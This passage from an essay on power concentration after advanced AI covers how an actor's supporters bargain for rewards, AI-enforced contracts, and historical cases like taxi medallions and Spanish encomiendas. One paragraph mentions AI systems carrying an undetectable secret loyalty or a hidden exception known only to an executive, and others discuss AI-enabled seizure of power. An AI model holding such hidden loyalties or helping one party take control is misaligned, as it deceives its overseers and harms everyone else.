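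But x and V measure what a reward is worth to the supporter, and the value of money to a person rises more slowly than the amount. If it rises with the square root, the 50-year reward has to be 676 times as large in money at an even chance of payment, and about 1.7 million times as large at one in a hundred. Many economists assume that value rises even more slowly, with each doubling of a person's wealth adding the same amount of satisfaction. If the immediate reward would double a supporter's wealth, the later one would then have to double it 26 times at an even chance, making him 67 million times richer. At one chance in a hundred it would have to double his wealth 1,300 times, which no payment could do. General prosperity raises the required reward further, because a supporter who will be rich in fifty years whatever happens has less use for another fortune.

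Some wants don't fade in this way. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a person might value two thousand years of bliss twice as much as one thousand, want as many copies of himself as possible, or collect galaxies for their own sake. An ideology can also use any quantity of resources. People with such wants could reasonably accept a very large late reward in place of a small early one. But their rewards would also do the most harm to a long reflection, because they want a large part of the cosmos or a say over what fills it. A supporter who wants a house, a pension and a good school for his children insists on having them soon, but he can have them without settling anything important.

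Moorhouse and MacAskill also think the timing of a bargain can change its terms. Early on, people may get most of what they want from goods that satisfy them quickly. Once they are very rich, they already have those goods, and their remaining wants may have no natural limit. If so, an actor that delays paying its supporters may face larger demands later, as well as the interest it owes them for waiting. It would do better to meet the modest demands early and leave only the large ones for later.

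### When AI can do the supporters' work

So far, every ruler has needed other people to fight, keep records, collect taxes and invent things. In the forum version of *How to make the future better*, MacAskill expects human labour to become worthless soon after AGI. He adds that a whole army and economy could in principle be built to obey one person. The essay itself warns that even democratic countries could become autocratic once their economies and armed forces no longer need human labour.

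The change could be quick. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that global human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI systems' intellectual work grows more than 500 times faster. If AI and human researchers contributed equally one year, and the AI contribution then grew 25-fold annually, the human share would fall from half to about 4% in twelve months. That resembles the shift from a 70% to a 30% chance of winning in the war example, which was too fast for a deal.

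People who do only a small share of the work can still have a lot of leverage, however. If AI systems did 96% of a project and people had to do the rest, those people could stop the project by leaving, and they might be in a stronger position than when there were many more of them. They would lose that leverage only when AI could do the last few tasks as well. Neither side would know exactly when that would happen, so both might misjudge it.

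Supporters would probably lose their leverage at different times. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science sooner than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, so AI researchers might be among the first to become dispensable. Replacing soldiers and police would require large numbers of reliable machines, which take longer to build than software. Investors would matter until the actor could pay for its own chips and power stations. Some allied states might keep their leverage longest. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control essential parts of the chip supply chain, and new chip factories are slow to build. MacAskill therefore expects these countries to have substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI.

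People who expect an AI to replace them will want more while they can still ask for it. In the simplified formula from selectorate theory, the leader must pay out 11 of her 100 units. If there is a one-in-five chance each year that AI makes the whole coalition unnecessary, the total rises to about 30, and with an even chance it rises to about 58. If the supporters know they will be unnecessary next year, she must hand over everything this year and nothing afterward. An actor on its way to independence may therefore have to give away the most just before its supporters stop mattering, and what it gives away then may last.

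Supporters could ask for high office as well as money. In *Accessing the State*, the political scientist Anne Meng argues that institutions constrain a dictator only when they change the balance of power between the dictator and other members of the elite. A minister with a high office gains resources, prestige and followers of his own, and over time he becomes a plausible challenger. The leader then keeps her promises to him because he could rebel if she did not. A party rulebook or a council with no power of its own does not protect him in this way.

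An ordinary office may not be enough for supporters who expect AI to replace them. A general would command nobody if machines did the fighting and took orders directly from the ruler, so he would need control over some of the machines. Staff of an AI company might insist that no single executive can change whom the systems obey, and an ally might insist on having its own data centres and a copy of the most capable model. MacAskill recommends several similar arrangements as protection against coups, including limits on what even senior executives can access and more than one supplier of military AI. Outsiders might therefore welcome the same guarantees that supporters demand out of self-interest.

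Supporters could also try to slow AI development, which would keep human researchers necessary for longer. Some AI staff have already asked for a slower pace. MacAskill suggests that a country with a large lead could deliberately keep human decisions essential during an intelligence explosion, to give institutions time to react. This would also prolong the period in which staff could set back development by withdrawing their work.

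Supporters probably have to obtain any guarantees early. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion. Besides lost leverage, their reason is that nobody knows for certain beforehand who will end up with the most power, so almost everyone has some interest in a fair division.

### Agreements that AI enforces

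AI might also make promises credible, which would solve the problem it creates. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligence to make unbreakable contracts possible. These would work like MacAskill's AI-enforced constitution, except that two parties would agree on the terms instead of one ruler setting them. For a treaty between countries to work this way, both would have to build all their military and police systems to comply with it, and each would have to verify that the other had done so. Verification would require methods for reading an AI's goals from its numerical parameters. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle, given future progress in such methods.

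A contract like this would greatly reduce the reward a supporter demands for waiting. If it raised his chance of being paid from 1% to 95%, the reward he needed would fall from 1,300 times x to about 14 times x for a 50-year delay, and from 129 times x to about 1.4 times x for a five-year delay. He would still be too impatient to wait a thousand years, but even an actor nobody trusted could afford to spend five or ten years on reflection.

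Such a contract could also make a bargain between rivals possible. MacAskill suggests that the United States might credibly promise to share the benefits of superintelligence with China and respect its sovereignty, in return for being allowed to develop it alone. He argues that a guaranteed 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. The guaranteed share is better only for someone who values each extra slice less than the one before, as most governments and people probably do. For someone who values every slice equally, the two options are worth the same.

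The drawback of enforcement is that the terms become fixed. Suppose an allied state gives its support in return for a tenth of the nearby star systems in 50 years. During those years, people reflect and conclude that nobody should own star systems. An AI built to enforce the contract would hand them over anyway.

The parties could agree that the actor need not hand over the star systems if reflection finds that doing so would be wrong. But an actor that controls the reflection can steer it to whatever finding is convenient. A supporter who thinks there's an even chance of this again needs about 26 times x for a 50-year wait. An expiry date would also weaken the guarantee. MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse after, say, 20 years unless people renew them, which is good advice where nobody yet knows the right answer. But a supporter who expects to have no influence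 in 20 years' time would expect his guarantee to end then.

Enforcement by AI may also come too late to help supporters. An AI that can compel a ruler to honour a contract must have some control over the machines that keep order, and a ruler who owns such an AI may no longer need soldiers. If AI becomes able to enforce contracts and replace soldiers at the same time, supporters will have little time in which they can rely on enforcement and still bargain for it. Simpler tools, such as AI systems that monitor compliance or hold assets in escrow, might arrive earlier, but they would still rely on a court or government that the ruler could not override.

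Supporters would also have to trust whoever built the enforcer. *How to make the future better* describes the danger that an advanced AI system might have a secret loyalty nobody can detect. A contract that looks unbreakable to the staff could contain an exception known only to the executive who ordered it. Until independent experts can reliably detect such loyalties and exceptions, p would remain well below 95%.

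### Whether an actor free of supporters would reflect

If AI let the actor do without its supporters, investors could not force it to sell stakes in the future and allies could not force it to give away territory, so they would no longer be an obstacle to waiting. It is harder to judge whether the actor would use this freedom to reflect well. MacAskill doubts it, partly because a dictator never has to hear an opposing argument.

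A ruler who depends on supporters may still be poorly informed. Egorov and Sonin (2024) observe that dictators almost always end up without reliable information, surrounded by loyal but incompetent subordinates. In 1959, the party chief of the Soviet Union's Ryazan region promised to triple its meat deliveries in a year. He met the target largely by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock and buying animals from other regions. Khrushchev praised him as a model, but farming in the region collapsed the following year. A ruler with honest and capable AI advisers would at least not have to choose between loyalty and competence to get accurate information.

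A more hopeful case for secure power is that it could improve the ruler himself. Past rulers had to fend off rivals, and losing power often meant losing their lives, which rewarded suspicion and cruelty. Many also robbed their subjects because they needed the money. A ruler with a loyal and vastly capable AI would face neither pressure. He could make everyone prosperous while giving up almost nothing, and he would have decades or centuries to test his opinions against an adviser that knew far more than he did. His final choices would then depend less on what he believed when he took power than on how he developed afterwards. Since most people wish others well, at least mildly, the average ruler in this position might well improve.

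Nobody has ever held power of this kind, so history can't settle the question. The argument works better as an explanation of past cruelty than as a prediction that security brings generosity, and the little evidence there is on wealth points the other way. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. A 5% return on that would be $800 billion a year, and billionaires give away around $50 billion, or 6% of that return. Their giving is a larger share of what they spend, perhaps 20% to 50%, and unlike a secure ruler, they have rivals to worry about. But most very rich people haven't lost interest in getting richer.

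The hopeful case also requires the ruler to put off irreversible decisions until he has improved. MacAskill describes how a government could become permanent in stages without planning to. Its leaders make themselves safe for ten years, use those years to make themselves safe for another twenty, and use those to secure forty more. At each stage they can sincerely say that giving up power now would let someone worse take over. They might also design the preferences of AI systems, and perhaps of the people who come after them. A ruler who designed the whole population to agree with him would hear no new objections when he consulted it.

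MacAskill thinks that people who gain absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. A reader who replied to the forum version of his essay was less sure, because someone who seized power with AI might need less skill at dominating people, and more technical foresight and understanding of what was at stake. The reader also doubted that dividing power would preserve honest moral argument, since AI systems optimised for persuasion may drown out human debate whoever is in charge, and suggested that a sufficiently wise ruler might deliberately build something better. The point about debate is fair, but the suggestion about a wise ruler assumes the wisdom that the reflection was meant to supply.

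Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* gives the most detailed estimate of how many people should hold power, using simple models to compare the benefits and dangers of adding power-holders. A single ruler may be surrounded by yes-men who depend on him completely, whereas equals can safely tell each other that they are wrong. Forethought expects most of the benefit of this criticism to come from going from one power-holder to between ten and a hundred. It expects further gains, up to about 10,000 power-holders, from including people with rare moral views, some of which may contain an insight that everyone else has missed.

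In another Forethought model, one person in 10,000 would devote most of their resources to what is actually best, an equally small number want vast resources for something incompatible, and everyone else is content with a pleasant life in the Milky Way. After a period of trade, the distant galaxies go to the first two groups in proportion to their numbers. With one ruler, the expected share of the possible value is 0.01%. With 100 power-holders it is about 1%, with 10,000 it is about 43%, and beyond that it levels off at 50%. Having more power-holders also raises the chance that one of them would wreck everything, if one person can do that. Weighing several such models, Forethought puts the optimum at between 10,000 and a million people.

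These figures depend on guesses about how common such people are, as Forethought admits, and a different guess could move the optimum by a factor of a hundred. The models also assume that power-holders differ as much as two people picked at random from the world, but a group that took power together would probably be much more alike. Thirty colleagues from one AI company, or thirty officials from one administration, might share the same blind spots and have less to teach each other than Forethought's numbers imply.

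Even so, the models suggest that a demand for a share of power differs from a demand for a share of the galaxies. The court that Myerson recommends is meant to make a leader pay his debts, but he also cannot dismiss its members for disagreeing with him. If officials, staff and allied governments used the last of their leverage to secure such seats, the actor would have to listen to them, but it would also lose some of its freedom to wait, because each of them could use a seat to press for something irreversible.

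## How rewards and promised programs become hard to undo

When an actor has to reward its supporters early, the rewards that reflection later shows to be mistakes become harder to take back with time. A ruler can formally cancel almost any grant, office or law, but people arrange their work and savings around what they hold. A supporter who receives a reward may build something around it or sell it, and its holders organise to protect it. Its price comes to reflect its expected future earnings, so cancelling it takes money from people who bought it in good faith. It has become a vested reward, which the holder can keep, sell or defend in law, and taking it back means dispossessing someone.

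### Selling a reward on

In *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975), the economist Gordon Tullock tried to explain why many government programs meant to help an industry do not seem to make the people in it better off. He argued that the gains went to whoever was in the industry when the program began. His main example was taxi licences, as the Independent Institute's *Freedom, Fairness, and the Transitional Gains Trap* recounts.

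Suppose a city stops issuing taxi licences, and the shortage lets each licensed driver earn an extra $10,000 a year. If the interest rate is 5%, a licence is worth $200,000, the sum that would earn $10,000 a year in interest. A driver who got his licence free on the first day is $200,000 richer. When he retires, he sells it to a younger driver, who borrows the $200,000 and pays $10,000 a year in interest, which uses up all her extra income. Later owners earn only a normal return on the asset they had to buy, as Holcombe (2019) explains in *Transitional gains and rent extraction*.

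If the city now gives a licence to anyone who asks, the younger driver loses $200,000 and still owes the bank, while the first driver, who collected the whole gain, loses nothing. The limit makes passengers pay too much and has never brought the younger driver a profit, but lifting it would ruin her.

Taxi owners may have wanted such limits from the start. According to the FTC, the US competition regulator, many economists think owners obtained them in the name of good service. Supporters of an AI company could similarly describe a private monopoly as a safety measure.

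In New York, where a taxi licence is called a medallion, the Manhattan Institute reports that prices rose by more than 2,700% between 1975 and 2013, and that one medallion sold for $1.26 million. The city had a little over 13,000 medallions, so buying them all back at that price would have cost about $17 billion. Medallion prices also rose faster than the Dow Jones share index, which gained 1,675% over the same years. Someone who bought a medallion in 1975 probably did better than normal, which means the 1975 price did not include all the later gains. Tullock's claim that the first owners take all the gains is therefore too strong for New York, though the buyers of 2013 were exposed to the loss he described.

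Kay (2004), in *nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, argues that New York could not deregulate taxis without wiping out the savings of owner-drivers. He doubts that a gradual phase-out would help, since nobody wants to buy an asset that is certain to lose value, but somebody would buy it at a lower price. In the example, a licence with ten years of privilege left is worth about $77,000. With ten years' warning, the younger driver, who borrowed the full price, would therefore lose $123,000 instead of $200,000, which is still a heavy loss.

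Dublin's authorities tried giving new taxi licences to established operators, who could sell them to newcomers. This compensated the people who stood to lose by giving them more of the privilege. The Irish High Court ruled against the scheme in 2000, and the government then lifted the limit on their number altogether, at great cost to people who had recently bought licences. Dublin is therefore a counterexample to Kay's conclusion that the bad effects of restrictive licensing are irreversible.

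New York's taxi medallions lost much of their value without any repeal, because companies such as Uber let drivers carry passengers without one. The teaching site Living Economics describes a near collapse of the medallion market by 2015, with lenders foreclosing on loans that exceeded the value of the medallions behind them. A dominant actor could similarly make a reward worthless by allowing something that competes with it. Supporters who foresaw this would ask the actor to promise never to allow such competition.

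If buyers doubt that a privilege will last, they lose less when it ends. If they think there is a 5% chance each year that the city will lift the limit, they will pay only about $100,000 for the licence, so that is all they can lose. An actor that convinces everybody at the start that a reward is temporary will therefore do less harm when it ends the reward. But the reward is also worth half as much to the first supporter, and the actor may have to give him more of it to keep him loyal.

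### Investing around a reward

A reward can become hard to withdraw even if nobody sells it. In *Policy Persistence*, Coate and Morris (1995) think this happens because people invest in order to benefit from a policy, and those investments make the policy worth more to them afterwards, so they push harder to keep it. They call the standard explanation, that beneficiaries form an interest group to defend the policy, seriously incomplete. If farmers can lobby well enough to keep a subsidy, they could presumably have lobbied well enough to get one, so the subsidy would exist today whether or not an earlier government had introduced it.

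Their model has one firm, one politician and two periods. The firm can operate in an ordinary industry or in one that the policy favours. The politician cares about society's total wealth but will sacrifice some of it for a payment from the firm. These numbers satisfy the model's conditions:

- The firm earns 10 per period in the ordinary industry. In the favoured industry it earns 15 with the policy and 6 without it.
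- Moving from one industry to the other costs the firm 2.
- The policy costs other citizens 12 in each period that the firm uses it.
- The politician will enact the policy for a payment equal to what society as a whole loses by it.

Suppose there was no policy in the first period, so the firm is still in the ordinary industry. The policy would raise the firm's second-period profit from 10 to 13, after the cost of moving, so the firm would pay the politician up to 3. Society's wealth would fall from 10 to 1, so the politician would want 9. They cannot agree, so he does not adopt the policy.

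Now suppose the policy was in place in the first period and the firm moved to benefit from it. Without the policy, the firm would have to move back and would earn only 8, so keeping the policy is worth 7 to it. Society's wealth would be 8 without the policy and 3 with it, so the politician wants only 5 to keep it, and the firm pays him. Only the earlier decision differs between the two cases. The firm is now willing to pay up to 4 more for the policy, twice the cost of moving, because it has already paid to move in and would have to pay again to move out.

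If moving were free, the earlier decision would make no difference. Coate and Morris therefore expect policies to last longer where beneficiaries have sunk more into them. They also assume that only the firm can lobby. If citizens could organise and bid against the firm, they would stop the policy. They might also stop it if they reacted to the first period by electing a politician less willing to take the firm's money.

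Cash requires almost no investment from the supporter who receives it, so on this account it gives him little new to defend. An allied state with privileged access to a dominant actor's AI, however, might rebuild its hospitals, power grid and army around that AI and dismiss the people who used to do the work. Losing access ten years later would hurt it much more than never having had it.

The model also gives a reason to refuse rewards that would do good for a while. Suppose the policy would bring citizens a benefit of 13, but only in the first period. In that period, citizens would come out 1 ahead and the firm 3 ahead. But the policy would continue in the second period, costing citizens 12 and bringing them nothing, so they would do better to prevent it from starting. Similarly, an actor that expects to be unable to end a temporary grant should decide as if the grant were permanent.

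### Organising to keep it

People who already hold a reward can also find it easier to organise. Coate and Morris mention a popular argument that a new policy lets its beneficiaries see who else benefits, so they don't have to search for one another. Many people also fight harder to keep something than they would have fought to get it.

Political scientists call these effects policy feedback, meaning that a policy changes the politics that will later decide its fate. Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, distinguishes two main mechanisms. Policies give people resources and incentives, and they also give people information and cues about how to interpret politics. A state pension, for example, gives retired people time to campaign and a reason to do so. If the government describes their contributions as savings, they may also believe they are withdrawing their own money. The second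 mechanism could also affect a dominant actor's supporters, who might accept losing something the actor had always called a bonus but regard losing a "founder's share" as theft.

*When Effect Becomes Cause* describes the research of its time on policy feedback as mostly anecdotal, and programs do not always create supporters who defend them. In 2021 the United States expanded its child tax credit and paid much of it to families monthly. According to research discussed by the Niskanen Center, people supported the expansion less than other programs because they did not see the families as especially deserving, and even recipients did not become advocates. Congress let the expansion lapse at the end of the year. A dominant actor's inner circle would probably defend its rewards better than the parents did, because its members already know one another and can threaten to leave.

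### Delivering a promised program

Some supporters want a policy more than a payment. They joined because the leader promised, for example, to end a disease or ban a weapon, and they expect her to do it. The public generally doubts that politicians keep such promises. In 31 of the 33 countries in an international survey, more people disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep their promises.

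Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017), in *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, found a better record than that. They studied over 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in the United States, Canada, Bulgaria and nine countries of western Europe. They counted a statement as a pledge only if someone could later check whether the party had kept it. A promise to cut a tax rate to 20% counted, but support for "fair treatment for all" did not. They then searched laws, decrees and budgets for evidence. In one test, seven researchers separately judged the same 40 pledges as fully, partly or not kept, and pairs of them agreed 93% of the time on average.

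An accepted manuscript of Thomson and colleagues' study covers a slightly smaller set of 18,743 pledges from 54 campaigns. Parties that went on to govern kept 59% of their pledges at least partly (5,044 of 8,547). Parties governing alone did better. British governments, all of them single-party majorities, kept 86%. In Sweden, single-party minority governments kept 87%, compared with 68% for a majority coalition. A summary of *The Fulfillment of Parties’ Election Pledges* on the journal's website gives an average of over 60% for US presidents' parties.

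After controlling for factors such as economic growth and how long each government lasted, Thomson and colleagues found that the odds of keeping a pledge were 66% lower for a party in a majority coalition, and 72% lower in a minority coalition, than for a party governing alone with a majority. A party that would keep 80% of its pledges alone would therefore keep about 58% in a majority coalition. Within coalitions, the prime minister's party was more likely to keep its pledges than its partners were, but control of the relevant ministry made no clear difference. The odds were almost twice as high for pledges that more than one partner had made.

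These figures count partly kept pledges as successes, so some supporters will have received much less than they expected. Parties also make pledges they know they may be unable to keep, partly to show commitment to key supporters. US Republican platforms regularly promised a constitutional amendment against abortion, which would have needed unrealistically large majorities in Congress. A dominant actor could not so easily blame its opponents for a broken pledge, because it can override them. But unlike a party, which has to face voters again within a few years, an actor that no longer needs its supporters may not care whether they are disappointed.

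A leader who does intend to deliver has to hire staff, sign contracts and approve a budget every year. People who had no part in the original bargain then come to depend on the program. Suppose an actor had promised the engineers among its supporters a program to build large settlements in space. After five years the program might employ 50,000 people, and factories and towns might depend on it. Even if the engineers by then agreed that settlement should wait for reflection, the suppliers and the towns would still have reason to object. To pause the program, the actor would have to satisfy far more people than it did when it made the promise.

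### How often agencies and programs end

The best-known support for the common belief that government agencies live forever is a 1976 study by the political scientist Herbert Kaufman, which has three weaknesses. Kaufman compared the US federal agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973, 421 in total, and found that only 27 had ended. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, objects that this method misses every agency that began and ended between those dates. Kaufman also looked only at executive departments, whose agencies may be safer than independent ones. Finally, the total of 421 includes agencies founded after 1923, which were counted only if they still existed in 1973. Only the 175 agencies from 1923 could have been counted as ending, so the rate was about 15% in fifty years.

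Lewis instead listed 426 agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997 and recorded when each one ended. He left out advisory commissions, multilateral agencies, and educational and research institutions. He reports that 62% had ended by the close of 1997, although his count of 251 endings is only 59% of the 426. His data contain 6,550 agency-years, so about 3.8% of agencies ended in an average year. If that rate held steady, half of new agencies would end within 18 years and about six in seven within 50.

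Lewis found that a change of party in Congress or the White House was one of the main causes of agencies being abolished. Parties that opposed an agency's creation try to abolish it when they get the chance. After winning Congress, the Republicans abolished the Bureau of Mines and most of its functions in 1995. They also abolished the National Biological Service as an independent agency, but most of its staff and work moved to the US Geological Survey, which had existed since 1879 and survived. Their attempts to close the much larger Departments of Commerce, Education and Energy failed.

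An agency's work often continues after the agency closes. Lewis counts an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions have changed, even if its staff and some of its functions continue elsewhere. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to take over the remaining work. The figure of about 60% therefore overstates how often the government gave up a task.

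In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) studied programs, which are closer than agencies to what leaders promise. They followed 2,059 federal programs established between 1971 and 2003, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Restructurings, cuts and terminations were common, and were most likely when the partisan makeup of Congress differed substantially from that of the Congress that created the program. Terminations jumped in Ronald Reagan's first year as president.

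The political scientist Eric Patashnik, speaking to the Niskanen Center, cites this study as finding that a program has a 4% to 5% chance of ending or changing form in each of its first ten years. At 4.5% a year, a little over a third of programs would end or change form within the decade. Patashnik thinks people believe programs are immortal because they remember the ones that lasted, such as Social Security, and forget the rest.

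Rewards that take the form of programs are therefore much less permanent than the taxi example suggests. An actor that planned to reflect for a century could expect most of its early programs to have ended or changed by then, if they did so as often as American ones. But its programs might last longer, because American agencies were at greatest risk when their opponents came to power. Nobody can vote out a dominant actor, so it would have to cancel programs its own supporters had asked for. Even at the American rate, about 82% of agencies would survive a five-year reflection.

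Even if an actor can close an agency and end its spending, it may not be able to reverse what the agency has done. A space agency might close after thirty years, for example, and leave behind settlements whose inhabitants do not want to return.

### Which rewards an actor could take back

An actor can usually dismiss an official in a day, unless the official has a fixed term or a following of his own. Cash is harder to recover once supporters have spent it, though the actor can stop future payments and tax what is left. Shares are harder still to take back, because courts enforce ownership and because holders sell them to others, as OpenAI's employees have done. By the time a government wants to cancel shares, they may belong to pension funds that had no part in the original bargain.

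Treaty guarantees depend heavily on their wording. The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan at the start of 1980, after giving the year's notice that the treaty required. Taiwan had relied on the treaty for 25 years and could not prevent this. An AI-enforced treaty would prevent a party from leaving this way unless its terms allowed it.

Someone who holds a veto can often use it to block the veto's removal. Amendments to the United Nations Charter, for example, take effect only if all five permanent members of the Security Council ratify them, so none of the five can lose its veto without agreeing. Vetoes also make other rewards harder to reverse. The political scientist George Tsebelis argues that policies change less when more players can block change, and the lower rate of kept pledges in coalition governments is broadly consistent with this. However, Thomson and colleagues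 found that ideological distance between coalition partners had no such effect on whether pledges were kept. They also note the objection that a coalition party does not hold a true veto, since the others may be able to govern without it. Someone who has a veto before a program starts can block the program and keep the question open, but someone who receives a veto afterwards can use it to keep the program going.

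Territory is hard to take back because people invest in it, sell it and defend it by force. Governments sometimes return it by agreement, as the United States did with the Panama Canal Zone, but people may also fight to keep what they were given. When the Spanish Crown tried in the 1540s to restrict its grants of Indigenous labour and tribute to conquerors, known as encomiendas, some holders rebelled. If the territory were a distant star system, an order to return it would take years to arrive.

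The table lists the rewards roughly from easiest to hardest to reverse, assuming that the holder objects and that no AI enforces the original terms.

| Reward | Who could reverse it | How | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | The actor | Dismiss the holder or abolish the post | Low, unless he has a fixed term or his own following |
| Cash | The actor or a tax authority | Stop future payments and tax what remains | Low for future payments, high for money already spent |
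| Program spending | The actor and whoever approves its budget | Stop the funding, or close the agency | Moderate, and lower in the first ten years; results may remain |
| Shares | The company or a government | Buy them back, or nationalise them with compensation | High cost, with more innocent losers after each resale |
| Treaty guarantee | Either party | Give notice, or break the treaty | Low in law if the treaty has an exit clause, but other allies may lose trust |
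| Veto | Usually only the holder | Persuade or pay him to give it up, or replace the institution | Very high |
| Territory | The holder, or a stronger army | Buy it, negotiate its return, or conquer it | Very high, especially after settlement |

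## Spain in the 1540s and Japan in the 1870s

Two governments have tried to postpone major decisions while armed supporters pressed them for rewards. In 1550 Charles V, King of Spain and Holy Roman Emperor, halted new conquests in the Americas while scholars debated whether such wars were just. In 1871 half of Japan's new leaders left to study the West, after those staying behind had promised in writing to make no major reforms until the others returned. Both governments were much weaker than a dominant AI actor would be, and two cases are too few to tell how often such pauses succeed. But historians know a good deal about what the supporters had already received, what they still wanted and what they did when the government refused them.

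### How Cortés paid his army

When Hernán Cortés captured the Aztec capital in 1521, he found much less gold than his soldiers expected. Bernal Díaz, who fought there, later recalled that a foot soldier's share was 50 or 60 pesos, about the price of a crossbow. Cortés also gave many of his men encomiendas, which let them collect tribute and labour from the people of certain towns. In return, they had to protect those people and have them taught Christianity. The holders did not own the land, and in law the people remained free subjects of the crown. Spaniards had already used this system in the Caribbean, where overwork, violence and disease had killed most of the Indigenous population of Hispaniola within a few decades.

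Cortés told Charles in 1522 that his soldiers' services and debts had almost forced him to grant them encomiendas. In 1523 Charles ordered him to stop and to cancel the existing grants. Cortés did not comply. He replied that the soldiers had no other way to support themselves and would leave, and that Spain would then lose the country. The crown gave way, and by 1536 it was letting a holder pass his encomienda to a child or widow.

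Charles wanted to decide how to govern the conquered peoples, but a subordinate an ocean away, who needed his men's loyalty at once, decided for him. A dominant actor might similarly find that its generals or managers have rewarded their own people in ways that settle questions it meant to leave open.

### The New Laws and the revolt in Peru

Moral criticism came mostly from friars. Antonio de Montesinos, a Dominican, denounced the settlers of Hispaniola in a sermon in 1511. Bartolomé de las Casas, who gave up an encomienda of his own and later joined the same order, campaigned against the system for half a century. On 20 November 1542 Charles issued the New Laws, parts of which appear in English in Fordham University's *The Laws and ordinances newly made by His Majesty*. The main clauses were these:

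- Nobody could enslave an Indigenous person for any reason, including war or rebellion.
- Officials, bishops, monasteries and hospitals had to give up their encomiendas at once.
- Private holders with too many people had to give some up. The law named several in Mexico, including the explorer Francisco Vázquez de Coronado.
- In Peru, the people most to blame for the recent feuds between the conquerors had to give up theirs.
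- Nobody could grant, sell or inherit an encomienda, and each one reverted to the crown when its holder died.

Most private holders would therefore have kept their grants for life. Conquerors in Mexico who had never received a grant were to get an income from the tribute that others gave up, and a dead holder's family might get a moderate pension. But settlers would lose the right to pass on their grants, and the pension depended on the judgment of royal officials they did not trust. Nearly every prominent settler in Peru had taken part in the feuds, so many of them could expect to lose everything immediately.

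In Mexico, the royal inspector who brought the laws suspended the most disputed clauses after the settlers protested. In Peru, the first viceroy, Blasco Núñez Vela, arrived in 1544 and insisted on enforcing them. The settlers rallied to Gonzalo Pizarro, whose brother Francisco had led the conquest. Núñez Vela made matters worse when he and his servants killed a royal official he suspected of treason. His own judges arrested him and put him on a ship, but he got free and raised an army. Pizarro's larger force killed him in battle near Quito on 18 January 1546.

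Charles had already conceded the main point by revoking the inheritance clauses in 1545, some months before the viceroy died, according to Lehigh University's *New Spain*. He then sent a priest, Pedro de la Gasca, to Peru with news of the repeal and the power to grant pardons. When the armies met near Cuzco in April 1548, most of Pizarro's roughly 900 men deserted or surrendered, and Gasca lost one man. Most of the rebels seem to have wanted secure encomiendas more than they wanted Pizarro as ruler.

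Gasca executed Pizarro and divided the rebels' encomiendas among men who had taken the king's side. Francisco Hernández Girón had fought for the viceroy near Quito and for Gasca near Cuzco, but he resented his share. In 1553, after judges in Lima restricted forced labour, he led his own revolt.

The settlers had a financial reason to be angry about the ban on inheritance. Suppose an encomienda brings in 1,000 pesos a year, and its holder cares about his heir's income as much as his own but discounts future income at 5% a year. If he expects to live another 20 years, the tribute for his own lifetime is worth about 12,500 pesos to him. If his heir can keep the grant until 50 years from now, it is worth about 18,300. The ban would cost him almost a third of the grant's value.

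A permanent grant would have been worth 20,000 pesos, only about a tenth more than the 50-year one. The crown could give settlers most of what they wanted and still recover the towns later, and it roughly did this. In the 1550s encomienda holders in Peru offered Charles's son, Philip II, millions of pesos to make their grants permanent. Philip was short of money and inclined to sell, but his Council of the Indies, which governed the American colonies, objected. Indigenous lords, helped by Las Casas, offered to outbid the settlers. Philip never completed the sale. His successors extended the grants a generation at a time, and in the eighteenth century the crown abolished most of those that remained.

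The New Laws therefore changed the encomienda but did not end it quickly. The ban on enslaving Indigenous people stayed in force, though settlers often evaded it, and in 1549 the crown forbade holders to demand labour in place of tribute. Historians who call the laws a failure are usually thinking of the inheritance clause, while those who judge them more favourably point out that the encomienda became more like a pension and less like private rule over a town. The settlers kept the tribute, but the crown had more success in limiting holders' power over the people who paid it.

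### Charles's conscience and his interests

Under the New Laws, the people taken from settlers were to pay their tribute to the king. Charles also had reason to fear that hereditary encomiendas would create a nobility he could not control from Europe. Fordham University describes a conflict between "feudalists", who favoured the encomienda because it reproduced the society of the Old World, and "regalists", who wanted to keep power in royal hands. On this account, moral criticism gave the crown a good reason for a policy that already served its interests.

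Some evidence fits this view well. In 1537 Pope Paul III ordered the excommunication of anyone who enslaved or robbed Indigenous Americans. Charles complained that the order damaged his right to colonise and pressed the pope to withdraw it, and the pope did. Charles evidently disliked moral limits that others could enforce against his subjects.

However, the New Laws also contain a clause that could have cost Charles money. The crown took a share of the pearls that Indigenous and African divers collected off Venezuela, and many of the divers were dying. The law ordered officials to close the fishery if they could not prevent the deaths, because the king valued the divers' lives more than the income. Officials did not close it, so the clause is better evidence of what Charles and his advisers thought right than of what they were prepared to enforce. Charles probably had real scruples but acted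 on them mainly where they agreed with his interests. A dominant actor's supporters would have similar grounds for suspicion if it asked them to give something up for the sake of reflection and then kept it for itself.

### The halt to conquests and the debate at Valladolid

On 3 July 1549 the Council of the Indies advised Charles to stop the licensing of expeditions without his express consent and the council's. Hanke (1942) quotes its reasons in *La controversia entre Las Casas y Sepúlveda en Valladolid, 1550-1551*. The council thought the existing rules were fairly good but was sure nobody would obey them, because the men on these expeditions were greedy, their victims were timid, and nobody who could restrain or accuse the men went with them. It proposed a meeting of theologians and jurists to decide how to conduct conquests justly.

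On 16 April 1550 Charles ordered all conquests in the New World to stop until a panel of judges had reported. History Today's *The Valladolid Debate on the Rights of Indigenous People* attributes the halt to his scruples. He chose the fourteen judges mostly from his own councils, and they met at Valladolid that summer.

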